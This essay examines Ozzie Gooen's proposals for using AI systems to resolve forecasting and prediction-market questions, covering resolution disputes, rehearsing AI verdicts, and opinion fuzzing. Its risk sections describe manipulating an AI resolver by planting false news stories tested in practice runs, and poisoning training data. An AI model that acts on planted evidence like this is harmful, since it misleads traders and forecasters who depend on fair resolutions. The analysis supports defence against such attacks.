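# Ozzie Gooen on using AI to resolve forecasting questions

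## What does it mean to resolve a forecasting question, and why is it hard?

Ozzie Gooen, a programmer and researcher, runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* entry describes it as a nonprofit, founded in 2019, that studies forecasting and epistemics (roughly, how people come to know things and could do so better). QURI's *Team* page adds that he founded Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In January 2025 he published an essay, "AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions: An Early Exploration", on letting AI systems decide how forecasting questions turned out, which people have mostly done until now and have found harder than it sounds.

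A forecasting question asks how likely some event is, usually by some date. Forecasters answer for points on Metaculus, mostly for play money on Manifold, and for real money on Polymarket. On Polymarket, the price of a share that pays $1 if the event happens serves as the probability. Resolving a question means deciding afterward how it turned out. The resolver is whoever or whatever makes that decision, and the resolution criteria are the written rules that define each outcome.

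In autumn 2025, for example, traders bet on when the US government shutdown would end. The contract's writer needed a source that anyone could check, and picked the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency in charge of federal staffing. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its site until the 13th. Because the contract resolved according to the site, traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their money. The political economist Andrew Hall describes this case in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*.

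Now suppose a forecaster had put 80% on the 12th. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If the resolver goes by the signature, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the resolver goes by the website, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. The forecast and the event are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from the resolution.

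### Where the rules run out

Whoever writes a question's resolution criteria has to guess which possible outcomes the criteria will need to distinguish. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Juan Gil explains in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* why the bet was hard to resolve. The company Supermeat had a test kitchen that served cultured meat but at first gave it away. It was unclear whether the kitchen counted as a restaurant, whether it was selling the meat, and whether "regularly" referred to the period leading up to the deadline or to any period before it. An arbiter settled the bet but was not certain the decision was right.

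Resolving a question also gets harder over time, because a news outlet named in the rules can close, or change its methods while keeping its name. One set of COVID-19 questions asked how many cases Johns Hopkins University would have "reported/estimated" by 31 March 2021. Testing was so limited that the reported count and the estimates diverged widely, and forecasters argued over which would decide the question. People can also tamper with sources. Hall mentions a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome.

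Tighter wording is the obvious remedy, but it can produce what Gil calls a misaligned question, one that may be perfectly clear but no longer covers what the asker wanted to know. Gil's example is a contract on the betting site Tradesports about a North Korean missile test. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the Department declined to confirm it because it treated the details as intelligence matters, so the contract resolved as No. A question can also resolve as Yes because of an event the asker did not have in mind. A forecasting tournament once asked about a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea, as a gauge of Chinese aggression. The criteria required a death, and they were met when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

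Some concepts have no single precise definition. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different ways to make "human-level AGI" precise enough to forecast. If an organiser leaves the term vague, forecasters talk about slightly different things, but defining it precisely takes a great deal of effort. Asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers helps, but it takes more resources, and near-identical questions are dull to forecast.

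An easy way to avoid this difficulty is to ask only about things that somebody already measures on a schedule. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier attempts at automation relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited the variety and usefulness of the questions.

### The Venezuelan election market

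The best-known recent case of conflicting resolution criteria is Polymarket's market on Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024. The rules named "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source and added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice", but they did not cover a conflict between the two. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner. The opposition published figures in which its candidate, Edmundo González, had won, and most outside observers found those figures more credible.

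A post written during the dispute, *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024), tracked the price of Maduro shares, which stood at 84% at one point after the vote, 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. Voting was already over, so much of the movement must have reflected guesses about the ruling. On 6 August, with $6.15 million bet, the market resolved to González. According to CriptoNoticias, Polymarket justified this by saying that credible reports were sufficient.

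Manifold and Metaculus resolved their questions the opposite way, to Maduro. Manifold's question resolved to whichever candidate the national electoral council declared the winner, which left little to argue about. Metaculus's wording was nearly as loose as Polymarket's ("official results" or "other credible sources"). According to the post, Maduro was probably the right answer under Polymarket's rules too, although nobody seriously believed he had won honestly. The problem was foreseeable, because the United Nations had found that Venezuela's 2018 election did not meet minimal conditions for a free and credible vote.

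In the comments under the post, one reader guessed that Polymarket had three to ten ambiguous resolutions a year among more than a thousand markets. Another argued that traders can price in the risk, since the bad rulings should roughly cancel out over many markets. The post's author replied that a price that partly tracks the resolver's whims is hard to interpret, because a fall may reflect news about the event or news about the ruling. The author added that disputes cluster in controversial cases, where people most need a source they can trust. This second reply seems to me to hold even if the overall rate of ambiguous resolutions is low, since the failures may fall on contested elections. The rate may not be low for questions about AI. A third reader guessed that a third of those on Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, were significantly ambiguous.

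### Who decides

Platform staff are the simplest resolvers. They are quick and can learn to be consistent, but consistency tends to mean following the text. A Metaculus question about a Democratic majority in the US Senate required 51 seats or more. The Democrats took control with 50 seats and the vice president's casting vote, but staff applied the 51-seat requirement. Staff can also annul (cancel) a question when no fair resolution exists, but then forecasters get no score for their work and the asker gets no answer. A trader who has hedged across several markets can fare even worse if one side of the hedge is cancelled and the other stands.

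Manifold usually lets the person who wrote a question resolve it. That person knows what the question was for, which helps when the wording doesn't match the purpose. But forecasters then have to predict the judgment of a stranger, who may have a bet on the question or may no longer be around when it closes. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018), Gooen suspected that a considerable share of individuals would fail to deliver a promised evaluation after a few years, and preferred organisations with a backup plan.

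On Polymarket, anyone can propose a resolution by putting up a bond, typically $750, and anyone else can challenge it. If the dispute persists, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. This process needs no trusted official, but voters can bet on the markets they judge. Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 Polymarket predictions that UMA votes had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, some voters held active bets on the market, and in every case they voted in line with their bets. The losing side therefore has no reason to accept the verdict as neutral. Still, these votes don't prove bad faith, since someone who honestly thinks the rules imply No will both bet on No and vote for it.

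A vote also doesn't make the outcome independent of the platform. After a disputed market on a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quoted a trader who said that Polymarket had changed the rules and that voters then had to approve the result, however ridiculous they found it. The trader claimed to have lost $500,000, so this account comes from someone with a stake in the outcome.

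In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim compares American accounting standards, which specify the details in advance, with international standards, which state principles and leave the details to a later procedure. Forecasting has mostly followed the American model by default. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, an expert panel launched in 2019, was an attempt to follow the international one. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI who were to rule on questions that no written criteria could settle.

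Its founders gave the example of someone in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 a program could learn to play Othello at a superhuman level purely by playing itself. The methods behind DeepMind's AlphaZero could very plausibly have done it, but nobody had built the program, so a literal resolver would have to mark the prediction wrong. A panel could rule on what the technology made possible. It could also take on judgment questions, whose answers depend on an evaluation rather than a recorded fact, such as how promising a line of research looks three years later. But experts' time is scarce, forecasters have to predict how the panel will rule as well as what will happen, and somebody on the panel still has to work out the answer. Experts can also have a stake in the outcome. Hall points to the committees of large market participants that decide whether a borrower has defaulted for the purposes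 of credit default swaps, which critics have accused of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings.

### Judging only a sample

Gooen's 2018 post proposed a way to use forecasters when a trusted judge has too little time to evaluate everything. For example, a reviewer whose ratings of research papers everyone trusts might have time for only ten papers out of a hundred. Forecasters would predict her rating for all hundred. She would then review ten chosen at random, and only the forecasts on those ten would earn money.

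This works because nobody knows in advance which papers will be drawn. If the judge can review *k* of *N* papers, each has a *k*/*N* chance of being drawn, and a forecaster's expected pay for a paper is *k*/*N* times the payment if it is drawn. Multiplying every possible payment by the same constant doesn't change which forecast earns the most on average, so forecasters still do best by making an honest effort on every paper. But the payments have to be larger. If a forecaster needs to expect $5 per paper to bother, and one paper in ten is reviewed, the payment on a reviewed paper has to average $50. The total cost therefore rises with the number of papers, even though the judge's hours stay fixed.

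In 2019 Gooen and several collaborators tried the scheme on Foretold, a forecasting platform he was helping to develop. They explain the reasoning behind it in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. In a reply under the post, Gooen says "amplification" was their word for what he had earlier called prediction-augmented evaluation. Some of the same people had set up the Resolution Council.

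The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than the continent's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. A random draw selected eight of the ten claims, and she spent six hours on them. She had access to the forecasters' sources and arguments during her research, but saw their numbers only after reaching her own conclusions, which she did not change.

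Nineteen forecasters recruited through effective altruism and forecasting circles predicted her judgments well. Their averaged forecast had a mean logarithmic score of −0.5, about what a person gets for giving 70% to something that happens. Her own initial three-minute estimates scored around −4, comparable to giving 5% to something that happens. Paid crowdworkers from an online platform did about as badly, but they had less information because nobody had told them who the judge was.

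Counting the value of the forecasters' time, a group forecast cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, and it yielded about 73% as much information per unit of resources. Together, these figures imply that the group supplied close to nine tenths of the information her research did. Most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have done nearly as well at a much lower cost.

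The experiment was a weak test of sampling, though, because the judge evaluated eight of the ten claims. It showed that a crowd could predict this particular judge, but not whether forecasters would try as hard if she judged only one claim in fifty. In two earlier, smaller runs, forecasters had predicted her poorly. She also used the forecasters' comments in her research, so some of the agreement may have come from shared evidence. The team considered repeating the exercise with the comments hidden.

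A reader of the post objected that forecasters who think the judge, Van Nostrand, is systematically biased earn nothing by saying so, because their pay depends on matching her judgments. The team had considered also asking forecasters for their own beliefs, and giving extra weight to those who predicted Van Nostrand accurately but still disagreed with her. They had also considered using several judges. They trusted her because she had published more than ten reviews and they had long known her work, but they conceded that this kind of trust is hard to pass on to outsiders.

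## What does Gooen propose, and what is his case for it?

Gooen proposes using an AI resolver to resolve forecasting questions. An AI resolver is a system built on a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT), usually with web search. The text of his January 2025 essay was not available, so this account of his case relies on what he wrote in the months before and after it.

Gooen set out the core of the idea in June 2024, in *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*. He argues that platforms have trouble with partly subjective questions because only human experts can resolve them, and experts have quirks that forecasters find hard to predict. His case for AI systems is that people can standardise and test them far more easily than experts, and it doesn't depend on the systems having better judgment. A forecaster predicting a panel's ruling can read what its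 members have written, but can't first ask them to rule on a hundred imaginary cases.

### Rehearsing the verdict

Gooen's example starts with the question "Will project X generally be considered a failure in 2026?" Nobody could score that question because it doesn't say whose opinion counts. He rewrites it to ask whether one particular AI system, averaged over 20 runs, will consider the project a failure. Forecasters can then write made-up reports from the future, give them to that system and see what it concludes. One report might describe a project that finished two years late but made a profit, and another a project that finished on time but lost its users. After enough of these tests, forecasters should be able to predict the system's judgments fairly well, leaving most of the remaining uncertainty about the project itself.

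The prompt is run 20 times because a language model can answer it differently each time. If a model has a 70% chance of answering "failure" on any one run, a single run gives the less typical answer 30% of the time, whereas more than half of 20 runs will give "failure" about 95% of the time. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the runs share. If the model rates famous projects too highly, the average will be too high as well. Forecasters can discover this bias in rehearsal and allow for it, but that only helps them predict the model accurately, and the asker still gets a slightly wrong answer about the project. In December 2025, Gooen returned to the variation between runs in *Opinion Fuzzing*, which proposes using sampling to reduce and explore it.

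Rehearsal could have helped with the Venezuelan election market. If the rules had named an AI resolver, a trader could have shown it, weeks before the vote, a made-up report in which the government and the opposition each claimed victory. If the resolver had given the same answer every time, traders would have known what they were buying. If its answers had varied, whoever wrote the rules could have fixed them before the vote. This argument for AI resolvers is fairly undemanding because it doesn't require the AI system to be right about Venezuela. But somebody does have to think of the awkward scenario in advance, and the two people who bet on cultured meat in 2016 may never have imagined a test kitchen that gave the food away.

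It also requires the system to be the same on the resolution date as it was in rehearsal. Gooen lists this as an advantage of language models, because a given version doesn't change over time and can return the same output for the same input and random seed. But he concedes that much of this advantage is lost once developers build other software around a model, because they change that software often and may be unable to restore an earlier version. An AI resolver with web search would include such software. He suggests a small, simple web service that offers several unchanging versions and that people trust to stay online. Someone would have to keep it running for as long as the longest question stayed open.

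A frozen model's knowledge also becomes outdated. Gooen notes that GPT-4 would probably be worse at forecasting the next year's US GDP in 2030 than it was in 2024, even with web search, because its background knowledge would be so old. He is writing about forecasting, but a model resolving questions about events long after its training would have a similar handicap.

### Cheaper answers and second opinions

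For factual questions, the attraction of AI resolvers is mostly their lower cost. Gooen thought in 2024 that software should be able to resolve most forecasting questions, either by querying a data source or by asking a person or a language model, but he warned that automating a task does not make the result cheap or good. Bosse and colleagues have since built a system that writes and resolves questions at scale. Resolving factual questions depends less on future models than anything else in Gooen's case, since it mainly involves finding a recorded fact and comparing it with the criteria.

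An AI resolver can also be useful without making the final decision. Gooen suggests running one on every question on Metaculus, Manifold and similar sites as an independent second opinion. The platform would expect a certain rate of error and review any human resolver who went well beyond it. If careful people disagree with the AI resolver on 5% of questions, someone who has resolved 100 questions should disagree on about five, and 20 disagreements would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

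The check is much weaker for someone who has resolved only ten questions, because two or more disagreements would happen by chance about 9% of the time. This limits its use on Manifold, which has many separate resolvers. The check could also flag the wrong people. Someone who writes questions that depend on local knowledge may often disagree with the AI resolver and be right each time, so a flag is only a reason to look at the questions.

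Forecasters expect platforms to use AI for more than second opinions. Metaculus (2023) asked by what year AI will resolve the site's yes-or-no questions. The 60 forecasters who answered gave a 70% chance that this happens by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2035, and the 2025 version of the question has already resolved to No. These forecasts are about whether Metaculus will adopt AI resolution, which depends on its users' trust as well as the models' accuracy.

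### A judge from the future

AI resolvers could add something new on judgment questions, as well as save money. In February 2025 Gooen published *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay arguing that AI systems could soon do the strategic analysis that people now expect from executives, think tanks and public intellectuals. He would like them to answer judgment questions such as what strategic mistakes Microsoft is making, or which public companies would be best off firing their chief executives.

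Gooen posted the same essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where a reader wished for a language model that would give reasonable advice on AI strategy, and for a way to check that advice. Gooen suggested that an AI system or a person write down a recommended strategy today. In ten years, the most trusted AI evaluator of the time would rate the strategy's strength on a numeric scale. Meanwhile, forecasting systems would predict that rating, so that people have an estimate now. He linked to a longer discussion of the idea, which may well be the January essay.

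The structure is close to that of the Van Nostrand experiment in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, which used random sampling because the judge's time was limited. An AI evaluator might be cheap enough to rate every strategy, which would leave the ten-year wait as the main drawback. People may not put much effort into a forecast that pays in 2035. Gooen partly answers this in his June 2024 essay, where he says that AI forecasters won't need formal resolutions as an incentive once developers have trained them. Users would still want some evidence that the forecasts were any good.

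Forecasters in this scheme are predicting a rating, and the rating may differ from the strategy's real merit. Call the rating *R*, the merit *Q* and the evaluator's error *e*, so that *R* = *Q* + *e*. If the scoring rule penalises squared error, the best forecast is the average rating that the forecaster expects:

E[*R*] = E[*Q*] + E[*e*]

The forecast is therefore a good stand-in for the truth when the evaluator's expected error is zero, given what people know today. The evaluator can make large mistakes as long as nobody can predict their direction, but forecasters will include any error they can predict in their forecast. Suppose they think a strategy deserves 70 out of 100, but expect the evaluator's developer to train it to penalize confrontation with governments, which would lower the score by 15 points. Their best forecast is then 55.

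Even so, a 15-point penalty doesn't distort a choice between two strategies if it applies to both. The danger is a bias that favours one of them. Such a bias is easy to imagine in AI strategy, where one option might be to slow down the AI companies, and one of those companies might have built the evaluator.

Hindsight is a smaller problem than it seems. The evaluator will know how the ten years went and may rate a strategy highly because it was lucky, but forecasters don't know today which strategies will be lucky, so their predictions average over good and bad luck. A strategy that nobody follows is harder to rate, because the evaluator has to work out what would have happened. A reader of the June 2024 essay described a case in which the United States had failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement. A forecast might have given it a 10% chance within a year. Then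 a new ambassador met every member of parliament, and the government signed. If she had never tried, an evaluator looking back would have seen only the failures and might have rated her plan poorly.

That reader doubted that language models could produce such a plan, and suggested giving forecasters a set of options, some from models and some from people, to see which did better. Gooen's scheme would allow that comparison, because it accepts strategies from both.

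### Choosing the evaluator

In Gooen's 2024 example, the question's writer chooses a particular AI system as the resolver at the start. In his 2025 comment, people agree now on a rule for choosing the resolver later. The later resolver would benefit from ten years of progress, which matters a great deal if current models are poor judges of strategy. But forecasters can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so they lose the chance to rehearse, which is the main advantage of the 2024 version.

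In the comment, Gooen proposes that people either use whichever evaluator is most trusted in ten years, or wait until an AI system reaches a set point at which they would trust it with the job. He doesn't say there whose trust counts or how to measure it. This may not matter much within one research group, but it would with money at stake, as the Venezuelan market suggests. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* recounts allegations that the rules were ignored and that participants had "their money stolen". If the rules had also left the choice of judge open, the losing side could have disputed that too.

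This rule also conflicts somewhat with Gooen's own view of how people choose whom to believe. In the February 2025 essay he says that the most popular intellectuals are arguably much better at marketing than at research, and that accuracy often does little to help an idea spread. If that holds for AI systems too, the most trusted evaluator in 2035 might be the most agreeable one. Elsewhere in the essay he expects trust in AI systems to grow roughly in line with their trustworthiness, as people use them and find out where they fail. He also expects effective altruists and others who already like forecasting to accept them sooner than the general public. The two views are consistent if a small, careful group picks the evaluator, but then the rule has to specify the group.

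Such a group could choose based on test results instead of reputation, and Gooen lists several tests for strategic ability. An AI system could predict how particular experts would answer a strategic question after thinking it over, play strategy-heavy games such as Civilization 5, or forecast events. He offers these tests in response to the objection that AI improves mainly at easily verified work, such as mathematics and coding. He replies that good code also has qualities that are hard to verify, such as elegance and ease of maintenance, and that models have been getting better at those. He adds that human strategists are just as hard to check. The reply about code is only partly convincing, because programmers usually learn within months whether code is easy to maintain, while feedback on a strategy for the next decade takes much longer.

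Another LessWrong reader worried about what would happen if the work succeeded, because strategic ability might be the last thing an AI system needs before it is powerful enough to take over the world. The reader preferred systems that were more passive but still authoritative. Gooen thought this picture was too simple, since he expects strategic skill to arrive gradually and to bring limited gains for some time. He also pointed out that an AI system can be good at working out what is true without having much agency or power. An evaluator fits that description fairly well, since it only has to read about a strategy and return a number.

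A forecasting record has an advantage over the other tests on Gooen's list because events eventually show who was right. Building a long record takes many resolved questions, so resolving factual questions cheaply could help people decide which AI systems to trust with the judgment questions. People would first need to check the accuracy of the resolvers used for the factual questions, since otherwise a forecaster could earn a good record by making the same mistakes as the resolver.

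## What could go wrong when an AI decides the outcome?

An AI resolver can misread a news article, apply the same criteria differently to two similar cases, or make up a fact. Andrew Hall accepts this in the a16z crypto article on AI judges, but argues that traders can account for a model's tendencies if they know in advance which model will decide: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Gooen's case for rehearsing the verdict relies on much the same idea.

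Allowing for the errors has a cost, though, because the forecasts then describe the resolver as well as the event. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from Gooen. Suppose an event is 98% likely, and the resolver gives the wrong answer 5% of the time whichever way the event turns out, which is about the error rate that Bosse and colleagues found for their own system. The resolver records a Yes if the event happens and it answers correctly, or if the event doesn't happen and it answers wrongly. The probability of a recorded Yes is therefore

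0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

For a forecaster who reports a probability *p*, the expected Brier score is

0.932 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.068 × *p*²

A forecaster who believes an event is 98% likely and reports 98% has an expected score of 0.0657, where lower is better. Reporting 93.2% gives the lowest possible expected score, 0.0634, so the forecaster does best by understating their confidence.

The gain from shading is only about 0.002 per question, and many forecasters wouldn't bother. The errors do more damage to the scores. The honest forecaster's expected score would be 0.0196 with a perfect resolver, and the 5% error rate more than triples it, even though the forecast was exactly right. On a market, an event that traders consider 98% certain would trade near 93 cents. A reader who knew the error rate could undo the shading, since (0.932 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.98, but only if the rate were the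 same for every kind of question.

FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, found that its AI agents had trouble resolving questions that require proof that something did not happen, especially in obscure bureaucratic matters. If a search for a building permit finds nothing, the ministry may never have issued the permit, or it may have issued it without putting it online. A resolver that treats a lack of evidence as a No will mostly err by recording a No for events that happened. If it misses a tenth of the events that happened and never records a Yes for an event that didn't, an event with a 90% chance of happening has only an 81% chance of being recorded as a Yes.

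Such a resolver could still look very accurate. FutureSearch also noticed that questions about whether something a large institution has announced will happen within three months almost always resolve No. A resolver that answered No to all of them would be right nearly every time, but it would miss the cases that forecasters most needed to tell apart.

### Feeding the resolver false evidence

Hall argues that a fixed model is harder to corrupt than a committee, because nobody can bribe it and its weights (the numbers set during training) no longer change. An attacker could still manipulate what the model reads, for example by planting a story in a news source named in the prompt. Hall thinks this would be expensive at a major outlet but possibly feasible at a small one, and he recommends relying on several overlapping sources. An attacker could also try to bias the model through its training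 data (data poisoning). Hall considers this less of a threat because the attacker would have to act long before the contract existed, at great cost and with no assurance of a payoff.

I think planted stories are the more serious problem. Suppose a trader spends $100,000 on Yes shares at 10 cents each, knowing the true answer is No. If a false story leads the AI to resolve the question as Yes, the shares pay $1 million. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected payout is $200,000, so the scheme is profitable on average if planting the story costs less than $100,000.

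A trader who can run the AI resolver on made-up reports can draft 50 false articles, find out which one changes the verdict, and plant that one. A human committee member who was offered a bribe might report it, but nobody would know about the trader's practice runs. The platform could hide the prompt, but then honest forecasters couldn't test the resolver either.

While building a tool for *Opinion Fuzzing*, his December 2025 proposal, Gooen saw a milder case of models following what they read. The tool asks many models whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. One statement was that there is at least a 10% chance that the US will no longer count as a democracy in The Economist's Democracy Index by 2030. Showing the models a particular article changed many of their answers, but showing them critical comments on the article had little effect. The article may have deserved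 its influence, but a resolver that gives much weight to an article and little to criticism of it would be easier to fool.

### Bias and wording

Hall also points out that a model has no financial stake in the outcome. He argues that its biases are its own, not those of an interested party deciding a particular case. But on questions about AI, such as the strategy ratings Gooen has in mind, the company that trained the model may be an interested party.

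A resolver with no conflict of interest also has to interpret vague words. Traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit to a particular event. He came to a NATO summit in an outfit that the BBC, the New York Post and other outlets called a suit, and the market initially resolved to Yes. UMA token holders challenged that result, and it changed to No. Hall uses the case to illustrate conflicts of interest. An AI resolver would have had no tokens, but its answer could still have depended on how someone worded its prompt. A careful model could answer No if asked whether Zelensky wore a suit, since it might judge the clothes for itself, but Yes if asked whether credible outlets said he did.

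Even prompt changes that keep the same meaning can affect a model's answers. A footnote in *Opinion Fuzzing* cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They measured this on LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to how much current models vary.

Even when the prompt is identical, a model's answers can vary. Siegel (2025), in *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals*, reports that results on identical tests could swing by up to 15% from one day to the next. His company, Scale AI, had been using language models to grade a chatbot for students on criteria such as staying on topic and not giving away the answer. The instability appeared with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

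Siegel traces the differing verdicts on identical prompts to how companies run large models. Many of these models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. Companies also process many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculation. The same prompt can therefore produce a different verdict depending on what other customers ask at the same time. This weakens Gooen's 2024 claim that a fixed version of a model can give repeatable answers. The claim may hold for a model that a platform runs on its own machines under controlled conditions, but a platform that rents a model from its developer can't count on repeatable answers.

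### Opinion fuzzing

To measure this variation, Gooen's *Opinion Fuzzing* proposes putting a question to several models in 4 to 20 wordings, and asking each model to answer as several different people, such as a specialist or a sceptic. The user then studies the spread of the answers as well as their average. AI forecasters already do part of this. The top bot in Metaculus's competition for the last quarter of 2024 ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six.

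In Gooen's made-up example, a user wants to know whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Combining 20 wordings, five models and four personas gives 400 answers. Their median is 62%, and apart from a few outliers they range from 35% to 85%. The user finds that asking whether the target is "achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 percentage points, and that GPT-5 gives about 45% when it answers as a policy analyst. The outliers, above 90%, are based on the assumption that the government will carry out its climate law aggressively. After correcting for the biases, the user settles on 55–65%.

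At the prices Gooen used, 400 short queries cost between 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the model. He suggests letting a language model plan the queries. It would spread the first 50 widely, look for anomalies in the answers, and use 300 more to find out what caused them.

A forecasting platform could write the whole set of queries into the resolution criteria, along with a rule for combining the answers. Rehearsals on made-up reports would then also show whether the verdict depended on the wording of the prompt. Gooen advises against the method for purely factual questions, which people can look up, so it would mostly help with questions that require judgment.

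Somebody still has to write the 20 wordings, and it shouldn't be a person with a bet on the outcome. The word "achievable" has a 12-point effect, so it raises the average by 0.6 points if one wording contains it and by 6 points if ten do.

Sampling across models can dilute the bias of any one of them, but it can't remove an error that all of them share. Suppose each answer is typically off by *s* points, and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The typical error of an average of *n* answers is then

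*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If *s* is 10 points and *r* is 0.5, averaging ten answers reduces the typical error to 7.4 points. Averaging 400 reduces it only to 7.1, and adding more answers would never reduce it below 7. If the errors were unrelated, averaging 400 answers would reduce it to half a point.

Gooen notes that the models share much of their training data, and that their developers use similar methods to train them on human feedback. If none of them has the information to answer a question, he writes, the result may be "a tight distribution around the wrong answer". A planted story could also lead them to the same wrong answer, since every model that searched the web might find it. Their close agreement could then make people more confident in a wrong verdict. Gooen also warns that simulated personas may not reproduce the disagreements of real experts, and that his method doesn't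 settle what background research to give the models.

### Choosing the resolver now or later

In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim argues that people should deliberately choose how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to a later procedure. The same choice applies to the judge, and Hall favours fixing it in advance. Whoever creates a contract would specify the resolution criteria, the exact version of the model, its prompt and the information it may use. A blockchain would record these choices so that nobody could quietly change them, and traders who disliked them could choose not to trade. On the resolution date, the platform would run the model as specified and pay out based on its answer.

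a16z crypto, which published Hall's article, is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in the field, and Hall advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The case for fixing the judge early doesn't depend on a blockchain, however. A platform could publish the model's version and the prompt on an ordinary web page, and anyone who wanted to check for changes could keep a copy.

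The main strength of a fixed resolver is that people can inspect it before they bet, but its weaknesses grow with the time until the question closes. If a contract closes in a month, the model will be almost as good at the end as at the start. Over ten years, attackers will have had a decade to find ways to fool it, and it may have to judge documents forged with tools a decade newer than the model. Somebody also has to keep the model running until then, and organisations change their plans. For example, Gooen announced in June 2026 that QURI was moving into maintenance mode, 17 months after his essay on AI resolvers.

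Choosing the resolver later would avoid relying on an outdated model, which is why Gooen's scheme for rating strategies in ten years' time does this. But forecasters would then also have to predict which evaluator will be chosen. Suppose a forecaster expects one likely evaluator to rate a strategy at 70 out of 100 and another to rate it at 40, and gives the first a 60% chance of being chosen. If forecasts are scored by squared error, her best forecast is 58, which matches neither rating. An automatic rule, such as using whichever model leads a named ranking on the resolution date, would reduce arguments over the choice, but the company that runs the ranking could change its methods or close.

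The timing also affects data poisoning. With a fixed resolver, the developer has finished training the model before anyone writes the contract, so an attacker can't add text about that bet to the training data. If the resolver is chosen later, an attacker can spend years putting slanted material on the web, hoping developers will train future models on it, but can't practise on a model that doesn't exist yet.

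A platform could combine the two by fixing the prompt and the list of sources at the start but letting the model change. It could also publish a set of invented cases with verdicts everyone accepts, and require any replacement model to reproduce nearly all of those verdicts. Forecasters would then have some idea of how the later resolver would rule, although the cases would cover only situations somebody had thought of. I would use a fixed resolver for short factual questions and this combination for long judgment questions, where ten years of AI progress could matter more than being able to test the exact resolver in advance.

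Despite the word "locked", Hall's plan still has people choose which models to trust, decide when to update the defaults, and work out what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. If they can overturn that answer on a live contract, traders again have to predict a human ruling. If they can only change the rules for future contracts, some traders will lose money because of the wrong answer, much as they did over the date of the government shutdown.

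He also worries that different creators will pick different models and prompts, which would split traders among contracts that are hard to compare. He proposes that the community gradually settle on a few well-tested defaults. A standard resolver would be easier to learn and test, but its mistakes would affect many markets at once, and a trick that worked on one market would work on all of them. A forum summary of Gooen's June 2024 essay, *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*, lists centralization among the challenges of building AI systems of this kind.

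Hall would have platforms start with lower-stakes contracts to find good defaults. That would expose many ordinary mistakes while little money is at stake. But few people will plant a false story to win $50, so a resolver with an excellent record on small bets might never have faced anyone trying to fool it.

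## What did he propose to do next, and how accurate are AI resolvers now?

Most of Gooen's practical suggestions from 2024 and 2025 were ways to test AI resolvers before relying on them, such as running one alongside human resolvers or keeping a few model versions unchanged for rehearsals.

QURI is unlikely to take these ideas further. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced that the institute would do no new research or software development. He was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, partly because QURI could not afford enough computing power and partly because he had become more concerned that powerful AI would arrive soon. QURI has enough money to keep its main tools online for at least four years, including Guesstimate and RoastMyPost, which uses language models to evaluate blog posts. None of these main tools is a resolver. Foretold, where forecasters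 predicted Elizabeth Van Nostrand's judgments in 2019, is closing.

A reader offered to take over QURI, but Gooen replied that there was little to take over, especially in research. He added that raising money had never been easy, and that two funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving, had closed fairly quickly. Coefficient Giving supported the most careful measurement of an AI resolver's accuracy discussed here, a study by Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch.

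### FutureSearch's resolver

Bosse and colleagues wanted to compare AI forecasters, which requires far more resolved questions than people can easily produce by hand. In the autumn of 2025, their system used news articles and company revenue forecasts to write questions due to close by the end of the year. In January 2026, it resolved 1,499 of them.

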